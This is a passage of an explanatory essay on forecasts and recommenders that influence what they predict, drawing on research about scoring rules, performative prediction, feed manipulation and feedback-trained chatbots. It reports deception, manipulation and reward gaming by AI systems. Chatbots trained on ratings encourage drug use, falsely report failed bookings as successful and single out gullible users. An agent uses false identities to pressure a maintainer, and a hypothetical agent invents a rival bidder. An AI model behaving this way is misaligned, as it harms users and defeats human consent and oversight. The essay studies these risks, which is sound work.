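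The error grows quickly as influence rises. If the fixed point stays at 60 per cent and the slope rises from 0.25 to 0.4, the best forecast under the quadratic score rises from 65 to 80 per cent, but the true chance after the 80 per cent forecast is only 68 per cent. At a slope of 0.5, the forecaster scores best by announcing that failure is certain, which makes the true chance 80 per cent. In the newspaper example with three fixed points, the forecaster also gets the highest quadratic score by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the chance of one to 94.6 per cent. The logarithmic score puts an unlimited penalty on being certain and wrong, so the best forecast under that score in the newspaper example is about 97 per cent.

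Real forecasts often cover more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes and a simple linear response to the forecast. They found the forecast with the best expected quadratic score in 948 of them; the other runs took too long. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the five announced probabilities and the five true ones, averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the worlds. It correlated somewhat more strongly with the position of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of the forecaster's influence (0.31). These worlds are simplified, and nobody fitted them to the way people actually respond to forecasts, so the results show only that errors of this size are possible without extreme assumptions.

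Choosing a different strictly proper rule can shrink the error for a yes-or-no event. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules in which the penalty for a given misreport rises exponentially with the forecast. To keep the error within one percentage point when the slope may be as high as 0.25, such a rule must penalise the same misreport about 270,000 times as heavily near 75 per cent as near 25 per cent. They prove that every rule that achieves very small errors has penalties that vary enormously across forecasts. A system trained on such a rule could make inaccurate forecasts wherever the penalties are small. The fix doesn't extend to three or more outcomes, because for any proper rule there are worlds where the error is at least roughly proportional to the forecaster's influence.

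### When the forecast guides a choice

The supervisor who must either rescue the bank or sell it might ask the forecaster for the chance of success under each option, then choose the option with the higher forecast. This seems safer because the true chance under each option does not depend on what the forecaster says, so a correct forecast always exists.

Boeken and colleagues show that the score can still reward a false forecast, using an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose the rescue has a 50 per cent chance of success and the sale 25 per cent. If the adviser reports both figures honestly, the supervisor chooses the rescue and the adviser's expected quadratic score is 0.75. If it reports 20 per cent for the rescue and 25 per cent for the sale, she chooses the sale, which halves her chance of success but raises the adviser's expected score to 0.8125. Nobody can detect the lie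 from the record, because the forecast for the sale was correct and the rescue was never tried. Boeken and colleagues also give the everyday example of a traffic service that invents a jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict, so that drivers take a more predictable one.

They then prove a general impossibility theorem. If nothing is known about how the forecast influences the choice, no ordinary scoring rule rewards correct forecasts in every case, apart from trivial rules that always give the same score. Avoiding this problem requires either knowing something about how the decision-maker chooses or scoring forecasts differently, and the remedies discussed later include both.

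### Retraining leads somewhere else

Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, drew the same distinction in machine learning in their 2020 theory of performative prediction. They started from the common practice of retraining a model when its accuracy slips. They define a model's performative risk as its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining on those data would return the same model.

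With f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p and squared error as the loss, the stable forecast is 0.6 and the optimal one is 0.65. (This function is a special case of an example in the 2020 paper, where the forecast for a coin flip changes the coin's bias.) Suppose developers publish a forecast of 0.2 for each of many similar banks. Half of the banks fail, since f(0.2) = 0.5, and the developers refit the model to those results. The new model forecasts 0.5, after which 57.5 per cent fail, and the next two versions forecast 0.575 and 0.594. Each round closes three-quarters of the remaining gap to 0.6, so the forecasts approach 0.6 rather than 0.65.

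Retraining stops at the honest figure because each new model is fitted to the failures that have already happened, without accounting for how its own forecasts will change the next batch. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. They think a system that reaches its forecasts this way is probably safer, because it reports what it believes and doesn't choose among fixed points to improve its score.

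A stable forecast is honest, but it can still lead to a bad outcome. In the newspaper example, retraining moves a model that starts at 55 per cent down to 10 per cent, and one that starts at 65 per cent up to 90 per cent. Both final forecasts are honest, but the small difference at the start determines whether the bank will probably survive. Retraining may also never settle. If f(p) = 1 − p, a model that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 indefinitely. The 2020 paper proves that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

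Much of the later research treats the optimum as the goal. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can have a far higher performative risk than the optimum, and develop methods for minimising that risk directly. This makes sense when the loss measures something the user wants to reduce, such as a lender's losses on its loans. When the loss measures only forecasting error, the same methods would move the bank forecast from 60 to 65 per cent, which would give the reader a worse figure and also weaken the bank.

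The optimum is harder to reach than a stable point, which gives some protection. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), retraining usually finds a stable point quickly if the data respond smoothly. Finding the optimum generally requires learning how the data would respond to every possible model. The optimum is also harder to check, because developers can confirm that 0.6 is stable by publishing it and seeing whether 60 per cent of the banks fail, but to confirm that 0.65 is optimal, they have to know what would have happened at every other figure. Repeated small adjustments are sure to lead to the optimum only if the performative risk is convex in the model's parameters. It is convex in the bank example, but would not be if the slope were above one half, where the best forecast is always complete certainty.

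Even a stable forecast may fail outside the group on which developers tested it. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study what happens when a model changes the behaviour of its test users, the wider public or both. In the worst case, the test users do what the model predicts, which makes it look accurate, and the public then does the opposite. They prove upper limits on the error, which loosen as more people respond to the predictions. Their example uses German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017 and a job centre that gives training places to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The more people the centre sends on courses because of the model, the weaker the guarantee of the model's accuracy elsewhere. Retraining on the altered data can restore part of the guarantee. These are worst-case limits, so the actual error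 may be much smaller.

### What the model assumes

The bank example involves one forecast of a yes-or-no event by a forecaster that knows f. More outcomes make the problem harder to fix, as the three-outcome theorem shows. The problem can also arise when the forecaster is unsure of f, because it can average over the possibilities, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out. Suppose it thinks depositors are equally likely to respond as in the table or to ignore the forecast, and that the bank's chance of failing is 60 per cent if they ignore it. Its best forecast is then about 61.7 per cent. Uncertainty reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it, as long as the forecaster has some idea which way people will react.

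The strength of the influence matters much more. At a slope of 0.01, the best forecast is a tenth of a percentage point above the truth, which no reader would notice. A little-read forecast of a large bank's failure may well have less influence than that, while one on every front page could have far more. The slope also depends on how many people consult the same system and how many related forecasts it publishes, since the forecasts can add to one another's effect.

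The results also assume that the forecaster chooses its prediction p to maximise S(p, f(p)), taking into account how p changes f(p). Under that assumption, the algebra proves that the forecaster has an incentive to steer the outcome. A model that developers only retrain on past outcomes does not maximise S(p, f(p)), as the drift towards 0.6 shows, so whether a real system would steer depends on how its developers train and select it.

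## When a trained system acts on that incentive

A score can reward a behaviour that a system never learns. For example, a model would score better on a test if it had memorised the test examples, but developers usually keep those out of its training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses cases like this to distinguish three grades of incentive. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if the learning method would find the behaviour more often than chance, given enough training and a large enough model. It is pursued if the system does it. The algebra of scoring rules shows only that an incentive to steer is often present.

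Suppose a news site scores its recommendation system on how well it predicts clicks. Some readers are harder to predict than others, and the system would score better if they left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. A learning method that grades each prediction separately hides this incentive, because the grades don't depend on who comes back the next day. A method that runs several versions of the system for a month and keeps the one with the best score exposes the incentive, because the readers lost during the month affect the score. Even then, the system may not drive anyone away, because it may be too hard to learn which articles put off which readers. The system may also drive readers away by accident, even when the incentive is hidden.

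### How an answer can change its own grade

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams of cause and effect to show where such incentives come from. A square represents a decision the system makes, a diamond represents its reward, and an arrow shows that one thing influences another. A dotted arrow into a square shows information the system has when it makes that decision.

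In the map for a system that learns to answer questions from examples with known answers, a dotted arrow runs from the question to the system's answer. Solid arrows run to the reward from the answer and from the state of the world, which determines the correct label. No arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, so the system cannot change the correct label and can earn more reward only by matching it.

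If there is also an arrow from the answer to the state of the world, the system can also score higher by making the world match its answer. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a service that predicts share prices and receives its score after people have traded on the prediction. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week and enough people trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt, which would give the service a perfect score.

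When developers train a forecaster on bank failures from past decades, that arrow is missing throughout training. When they publish its forecasts and train it on what happens next, the arrow is there, but the learning method may still ignore it. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates how the penalty would change if the forecast were slightly different and the outcome stayed the same. Take again a bank whose chance of failing is f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p once the system has published p. Under squared error, gradient descent works on average with the slope 2(p − f(p)), which is zero at the honest forecast of 0.6, so the forecast stays there. The true slope of the average penalty also includes the effect of the forecast on the bank:

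1.5(p − f(p)) + 0.25(1 − 2f(p)).

This equals −0.05 at a forecast of 0.6, so a slightly higher forecast would lower the penalty. The value reaches zero only at 0.65. The incentive is present but hidden, because gradient descent never calculates the part of this value that comes from influence.

A system trained by reinforcement learning can come to act on the incentive without calculating it. The system tries different outputs, and training shifts it towards those that scored well, whatever the reason. Suppose it publishes a 60 per cent chance of failure for some banks and 65 per cent for other, similar ones. The higher forecast scores 0.00125 more on average, so training will favour it if it runs for long enough. But the gap is tiny compared with the chance variation in which banks fail. It would take about 79,000 forecasts at each figure before the gap was twice its standard error, the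 typical size of a chance difference. A real system might therefore never act on the incentive, even though it exists. If forecasts had a stronger influence, with a slope of 0.4 for f, the best forecast would be 80 per cent, and about 5,500 forecasts at each figure would be enough to tell it from the honest one.

### Tests on simple learners

Krueger and colleagues studied auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. They tested whether a learner would bring about such a shift to improve its score when its designers had not intended it to. Their environments were so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed.

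In the first test, a learner makes two predictions at each step, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂. The targets, y₁ and y₂, vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if ŷ₂ is above 0.5, y₁ will be exactly zero at the next step. The learner can therefore make one prediction worse now to make the other target easier to predict later. Holding ŷ₂ just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on y₂ but removes the variance of y₁, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is more than 0.25.

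Learners that used only gradient descent passed the test, keeping ŷ₂ near zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly varies the learners' settings. With large populations, learners trained this way often failed the test. A learner whose ŷ₂ happens to be above 0.5 has an easier target at the next step, so it can score well and be copied. Population-based training revealed the incentive even though learners were still scored on squared error.

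The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. In any round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round's reward. An agent that always cooperates averages zero points per round, and one that always defects averages minus a half. The agents were supposed to maximise only the current round's reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. They almost always did so without population-based training, but large populations trained with it often learned to cooperate.

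The agents cooperated even when population-based training compared them after every round, so looking further ahead cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation between rounds also plays a part. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to have a better reward when the agents are compared. They tested each explanation separately. When a second layer of reinforcement learning maximised total reward, cooperation appeared only if the total covered more than one round.

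One experiment tested correlation without competition by using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. This result needed an artificial start, in which the agent had a stored memory of a bad result from defecting and began in the favourable state. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a system can fail to be myopic even when its training objective is myopic, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

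Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. When the system showed a type of reader an article in the top position, those readers became more interested in similar articles, and more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the article appealed to them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

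Krueger and colleagues also compared systems with the same accuracy, because more accurate systems might cause more drift for reasons other than the incentive. Population-based training caused more drift only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and it caused less drift when accuracy was low. This suggests that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive. The result also required the mix of readers to change faster than their interests, and the simulation had drift built in. The next section takes up the separate question of how far real recommenders change people's tastes.

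These experiments are six years old and used very small models, but later theory helps explain their results. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that repeated gradient descent, which ignores the forecaster's influence, ends at or near a fixed point. This is consistent with the behavior of the learners that passed. Selection can also happen without a special algorithm. If customers drop forecasting services with poor records, the remaining services may include some whose forecasts helped bring about the events they predicted. Competition between companies could therefore reveal an incentive that each company's training had hidden.

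### Could a model trained only on past text learn to steer?

Developers first train a large language model to predict existing text, which it cannot influence. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that it might nevertheless steer outcomes when people later ask it about the future. The argument has five steps:

1. The model's own predictions never affected the text in its training data, so training does not reward it for taking account of its influence.
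2. The text also contains no case in which the model's prediction should have changed the world but didn't, so training does not punish it for taking account of its influence.
3. The text does contain people reasoning about how others will react to forecasts, including their own. A model that predicts such text well may learn to reason in the same way.
4. The future that users ask about will contain people who consult predictive models, including this one. To predict that future, the model may have to work out what it will itself predict.
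5. One way to do this is to solve for a self-consistent forecast, a fixed point. If there are several, the most accurate choice is one whose publication makes the outcome nearly certain, so a model that chooses for accuracy will choose for influence.

After the first two steps, whether a model acts on the incentive depends on generalisation, meaning how it extends what it has learned to situations unlike its training. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible that models will generally maximise accuracy, and dangerous if they do, but they do not claim that this will happen. A model might instead follow the loop of predictions about predictions for a few rounds and stop, or replace the rest of the loop with a guess about what such models usually forecast.

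They also doubt that people would stop a bad forecast from coming true by refusing to act on it. Even if every shareholder wants the price to rise, one who reads a trusted forecast of a fall is still better off selling. And if people did reject forecasts that looked bad to them, a model searching for self-consistent forecasts would be left with predictable futures that look good but may not be.

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the characters have this dispute about a powerful prediction machine. An intern argues that several different forecasts would each come true if the machine made them, so it must somehow choose between them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its outputs towards what it has observed, so it may cycle between forecasts without ever settling on a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine to a prediction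 market, where a trader profits most by predicting events that nobody else expected. If parts of the machine compete like traders, they could gain by making the world more surprising, whereas a single forecaster gains by making it more predictable. Demski has said that he isn't confident in any character's view, and that he partly meant the ending to show that none of them had got it right.

The argument against Hubinger and colleagues' view starts from the same fact about the training data. Gradient descent on past text keeps whatever helps to predict that text, and a procedure for finding self-fulfilling forecasts doesn't help. A model also has no special access to itself. If its data mention a forecasting system, it can learn about that system as it would learn about a bank, without recognizing that the system is itself. It also can't look up its own forecast while it is still computing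 it. Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained on labels that its answers don't affect to keep acting as if this were true after deployment, when its answers might affect them.

This expectation is reasonable for a narrow model that turns a bank's accounts into a probability, because its task never required it to represent its readers. The expectation is less secure for a language model trained on text about language models and their users, particularly if it is told that the central bank will publish its answer. Such a model already has what it needs to reason about its influence, and it might be simpler for it to model "the forecaster" by reusing its own way of making predictions than by learning a separate description. Training on past text gives both kinds of reasoning the same score. The argument therefore shows that steering is possible, but not how likely it is. Newer training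 data also weaken the first step, because earlier models may have influenced some of the text, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a close predecessor's influence is close to self-reference.

A model may not need to recognise itself to make self-fulfilling predictions. John Maxwell's 2019 essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a predictor with only a blurry, outside view of itself, and suggests that belief in a "superpredictor" could be enough. If a model has learned that a certain forecaster is nearly always right, supposing that this forecaster has announced a crash makes a crash seem likely, and the same is true of a boom.

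Self-fulfilling forecasts can also come to dominate without any reasoning about influence. Suppose a predictor announces either A or B, and announces A with a probability equal to its estimate of how often A happens. A follows 99 per cent of the time when it announces A, and B always follows when it announces B. If its first estimate for A is 50 per cent, A happens in 49.5 per cent of cases. Developers refit the predictor to each new batch of results, and its estimate for A falls to about 18 per cent after 100 rounds and 2.5 per cent after 300. It ends up almost always announcing B, the outcome it can predict perfectly. Each refit only copied the latest frequencies, though an observer might well conclude that the predictor had learned to steer outcomes.

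This possibility has influenced at least one proposed design. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI forecaster could predict events as though it did not exist or had no effect on the world. A later section examines this remedy and several others.

### Forecasters trained on real events

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a language model to forecast real events. The model reasons in writing, gives a probability and is scored on it. This method can reveal an incentive that would stay hidden under gradient descent on known labels, so it matters whether the forecast could have affected the outcome.

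Training could not reward a model for influencing outcomes if developers used only questions that were settled before training began and showed the model only information from before the outcomes. This training might even teach the model to ignore its influence. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that a bank will fail, but answers 65 per cent because publishing the forecast would frighten depositors. If the question is an old one, nobody reacts, so the chance stays at 60 per cent and the model loses 0.0025 points on average. Here the second step of Hubinger and colleagues' argument fails, because training penalises the model for taking account of its influence. The model might not keep ignoring its influence, though, if it can distinguish old questions from live ones.

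With live questions, the forecast still cannot affect the outcome if the developers keep it secret until the event is over, but it can if they publish it earlier and then use the result as a reward or to choose between versions of the model.

Neither the simulations of Krueger and colleagues nor the argument of Hubinger and colleagues shows that a deployed forecaster has deliberately steered anyone. Researchers can at least test whether a live system influences what it predicts. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014) introduced small random variations and checked whether they affected the data the system later received. They piloted this method on a predictive system in a search engine. It can detect influence, but that influence may be accidental.

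To show that a forecaster had learned to steer, developers would need to compare training methods. They could publish forecasts from two copies of a system, updating one by gradient descent that treats each outcome as fixed and the other by reinforcement learning on its score. In the bank example, the first copy would stay at the honest figure and the second would drift above it. A consistent gap in the direction that makes outcomes easier to predict would be evidence that the second copy had learned to use its influence. If that influence were as weak as in the bank example, the test would need tens of thousands of forecasts.

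## Changing people so that a goal is easier to reach

Developers score many AI systems on what people do, not on how well the systems predict it. A social media feed, for instance, chooses posts to get clicks or viewing time. It can raise its score by finding posts that suit its users, or by changing the users so that they click more.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known case that feeds change their users. In written evidence to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*), he argued that systems trained to maximise clicks learn to make people's behaviour easier to predict. He added that people with extreme views are probably more predictable, so one would expect feeds to polarise users even though the algorithms have no political leaning.

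This claim is right only if three things are true: a system that maximises clicks gains by changing people, its learning method can find and follow that incentive, and real feeds have changed people in this way. In July Russell based the claim on "theoretical analysis and simulations" and said that the companies' secrecy made it impossible to test in large experiments. In December he dropped that qualification, writing in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), for another Senate event, that recommender systems "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies", though he cited no new experiment on feeds.

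### When changing a user pays

Suppose a feed shows a user 20 posts, one at a time, and scores a point for each click. She clicks on ordinary posts half the time. The feed could instead show her posts about a local feud. At first she clicks on only 30 per cent of these, but each post has a 20 per cent chance of making her a keen follower of the feud, who clicks 90 per cent of the time.

The chance that she is still unconverted at showing t is 0.8^(t−1), so pushing produces an average of 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.8^(t−1) clicks at that showing.

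| Showing | Clicks from this showing if the feed pushes | Total if it pushes | Total from ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 15.03 | 10.00 |

Pushing overtakes ordinary posts at the sixth showing and earns about 15 clicks over all 20, while ordinary posts earn 10. A system trained to maximise only the next click never pushes, because pushing at first has a 0.3 chance of a click and an ordinary post has a 0.5 chance. A system trained to maximise the total over 20 showings does better by pushing from the start. Developers call the period over which a system adds up its rewards its horizon. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a feed can't make somebody addicted in a single step, but a capable system might do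 it over many. Some systems have no fixed horizon and count each later reward for a little less. Over a long series of showings, such a system would do better by pushing if each showing counted for more than about 71 per cent as much as the one before.

The result depends heavily on how easily people change. If each post had only a 2 per cent chance of converting the user, pushing would get about 8 clicks over 20 showings and would not overtake ordinary posts until the 45th showing. Someone who opens a feed every day sees far more than 45 posts, so even a small chance might be enough if the change lasts. But as with the bank forecasts, random variation may hide a small gain. Showing people more of what they already like gets more clicks immediately, so a system will usually learn to do that first.

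Predictability matters less than Russell's wording suggests. A system that maximises clicks gains nothing from a user who never clicks, even though she is perfectly predictable. Predictability helps the system only when it can pick, from many posts, one that the user is almost sure to click. Russell's argument about polarisation therefore holds only if people with extreme views click more reliably on something the feed can offer. He presented their predictability as common sense and gave no measurements.

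A system with a short horizon can still convert people by accident. If the user clicked on feud posts 55 per cent of the time from the start, a system maximising the next click would show her those instead of ordinary posts, which would convert her.

### Simulated feeds

Two groups of researchers tested in simulations whether a learning system would find this kind of strategy. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied user tampering, their term for a feed manipulating users' opinions to increase their engagement over time. They call tampering learnable if the system can influence users' opinions and would earn more reward by doing so. A system exploits tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. The distinction between learnable and exploited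 tampering is close to that between an incentive that is present and one that a system pursues. The test for exploitation is slightly too broad, because a system that merely followed its users' changing tastes might also make different recommendations in the two cases.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user began by clicking on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. When the feed showed partisan users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which seeing opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but they greatly simplified the finding.

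The feed was trained with Q-learning to maximise clicks over the whole series. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the series on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which hardened their views, and showed them left-wing articles in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no such opportunity with centrists, so it mostly showed them centrist articles. The feed used the same strategy on partisan users with click rates that did not appear in training.

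A much cruder policy earned similar rewards by recommending sources at random for the first ten showings and then keeping to whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this worrying, because training repeatedly led to the manipulative strategy when a safer one would have done about as well. The result also means that manipulation added little to the feed's reward, even in a world that rewarded it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the random recommendations would have included some opposing articles, which would also have hardened users' views.

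In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) simulated users who partly adapted their tastes to the content they expected to see, an idea from economics. Each taste was a direction on a circle. All the users began near 130 degrees, but those with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a feed could get more engagement from them.

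A feed trained by reinforcement learning on long-term engagement scored 7.49 over ten steps, against 5.71 for a myopic feed. When Carroll and colleagues valued the same choices by users' original tastes, the long-horizon feed scored −0.08 and the myopic feed 1.99. Users valued the long-horizon feed's content only because the feed had changed what they liked. It also pushed their tastes strongly towards one region of the circle. The myopic feed had a similar but weaker effect.

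In both simulations, the researchers assumed from the start that a feed could change people and would gain by it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which the system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. The simulations are therefore good evidence that ordinary learning methods can follow the incentive when it is strong enough, but not evidence about how strong it is for real users. The horizon condition is at least realistic, since YouTube and Meta have both researched training recommenders by reinforcement learning. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

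### What experiments on real feeds can show

Click records can't show whether a recommender system has changed its users' preferences, because a click isn't the same as a preference. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) point out that these systems predict clicks in the hope of identifying what people want, although people can click mindlessly. If a user clicks on more angry posts this month than last, the feed may have changed her tastes, but she may also have been tired, or the news may have been worse.

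Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study which found that the main feed on X (formerly Twitter) treats outrage as interest when selecting posts. This suggests that the feed gives people what they react to rather than what they want, but it does not show that the feed has changed what they want. If anything, people who still want something different from what the feed shows them have not fully adapted to it.

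To find out whether a feed changes people, researchers have to assign users to different feeds at random. Academics working with Meta did this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election and published their results in July 2023. For three months, some users saw posts chronologically instead of in the algorithm's order. They spent less time on the sites, but their political attitudes did not change measurably.

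This result is evidence against a large, quickly reversible effect on political attitudes. It is weaker evidence about lasting changes, because most users had already spent years with the algorithmic feed. In the click example, a converted user stays converted, so moving her to a neutral feed afterwards would not reveal the change.

Another team reordered people's X feeds for about ten days during the 2024 election campaign, showing them more or fewer posts hostile to political opponents. Participants' feelings towards the other party moved by about two points on a 100-point scale. This supports the premise that a feed can change people, at least slightly and for a short time. But the researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment can't show that an engagement-maximising algorithm has learned to do the same.

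A direct test of Russell's claim would compare two versions of a feed, one trained to maximise immediate clicks and the other to maximise engagement over months. After some months, both groups of users would switch to the same neutral feed. If the long-horizon group still chose different content, of a kind that gets more clicks, that would be good evidence that the algorithm had changed its users in a profitable direction. Surveys could help show whether their tastes had changed or only their habits. An outside team can't easily run such a test. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that monitoring a live feed is difficult without its owner's permission, which owners seldom give for research that might damage their reputation.

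### Language models trained on users' ratings

Russell expected language models to manipulate people because they imitate human writing and may pick up human goals such as persuasion. Developers can also give a chatbot the same incentive to change people that a social media feed has, by training it on its users' reactions.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers thumbs up or thumbs down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more answers like the well-rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones, then repeated the process with the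 new version.

The conversations fell into four groups. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and gave it good ratings if it supported them. In the second, users asked political questions and preferred answers that agreed with them. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the fourth, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed, which users could not see.

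The chatbot began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political opinions, and told people that failed bookings had succeeded. When advising undecided users, it left out the dangers, which made them more likely to go ahead. Larger Google Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Only some of this involved changing people. A chatbot that agrees with a user's politics satisfies a preference she already has. The advice to undecided users is closer to the click example, because the chatbot affected what they did and their experience then affected their ratings. The researchers made the harmful choice turn out pleasantly, which they admit was unrealistic. The clearest case came after failed bookings, when the chatbot sometimes suggested that the trip might be a bad idea. A user who no longer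 wants a ticket has no reason to complain about not getting one. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so none of this required a long horizon.

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with different proportions of gullible users. Even when only 2 per cent were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information about each user. It encouraged them to do harmful things and gave everyone else suitable advice.

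A made-up example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 2 per cent of users are gullible, and harmful encouragement raises their ratings by half a point but lowers everyone else's by half a point. Encouraging everybody lowers the average rating by 0.48 points, but encouraging only the gullible users raises it by 0.01. That gain is tiny, but the other 98 per cent never see the harmful answers and so can't rate them down. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

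Williams and colleagues then tried two ways to prevent the behaviour. One was to add standard safety examples to the training data, in some runs as much as three-quarters of the total. The chatbot remained harmful in therapy conversations but did better on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved. Even without the added examples, training on ratings often did not change scores for flattery or toxic language. When only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the scores did not differ from the original model's, presumably because the tests lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

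They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of the filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter let through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of them, which is harder to detect.

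When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. This does not show that the chatbot planned to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced its answer.

The study's main weakness is that its users were language models following instructions, some of which told them to reward bad advice. The study shows that models trained this way will learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real people would respond the same way. The models were also small, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make manipulation worse.

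Experiments with real people support part of the result. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human approval led models to mislead their evaluators. The models became better at making wrong answers to factual and coding questions look right, and the evaluators sometimes approved those answers.

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users excessively. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The small group of users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the effect of training on ratings can't be isolated, but the case does show that approval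 from ordinary users can rise while a model gets worse.

### Plans that need somebody's consent

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, often needs a person's agreement to continue. Suppose an agent has to raise new capital for a bank, and the shareholders must vote on its plan. The agent can try to win the vote by improving the terms or explaining them more clearly, but it can also invent a rival bidder or a deadline. If its score depends only on whether the bank gets the money, a vote won by deception scores as well as one won on the merits, even though the vote is meant to let shareholders stop a bad plan.

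The agent has to influence the shareholders only until they vote, whereas the feed benefits only if the user's new interest lasts. Deception can therefore help the agent even if it has a short horizon and the shareholders discover the truth the next day. The agent also doesn't need to have learned the tactic from earlier shareholder votes. If it can plan, it may work out that a person's refusal is the remaining obstacle and look for ways around it.

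The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (AISI, August 2026) describes an agent that used false identities during a security test to press a software maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, but the institute had deliberately given it internet access and disabled some safeguards. The institute could not be certain that the agent had recognized the maintainer as a real person rather than part of a fictional test.

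## Where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins

An agent that invents a rival bidder to win a shareholders' vote is manipulating the shareholders on almost any definition. It is harder to say whether a forecaster manipulates people when it steers them with a prediction that turns out to be right. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and they disagree about cases like the forecaster's.

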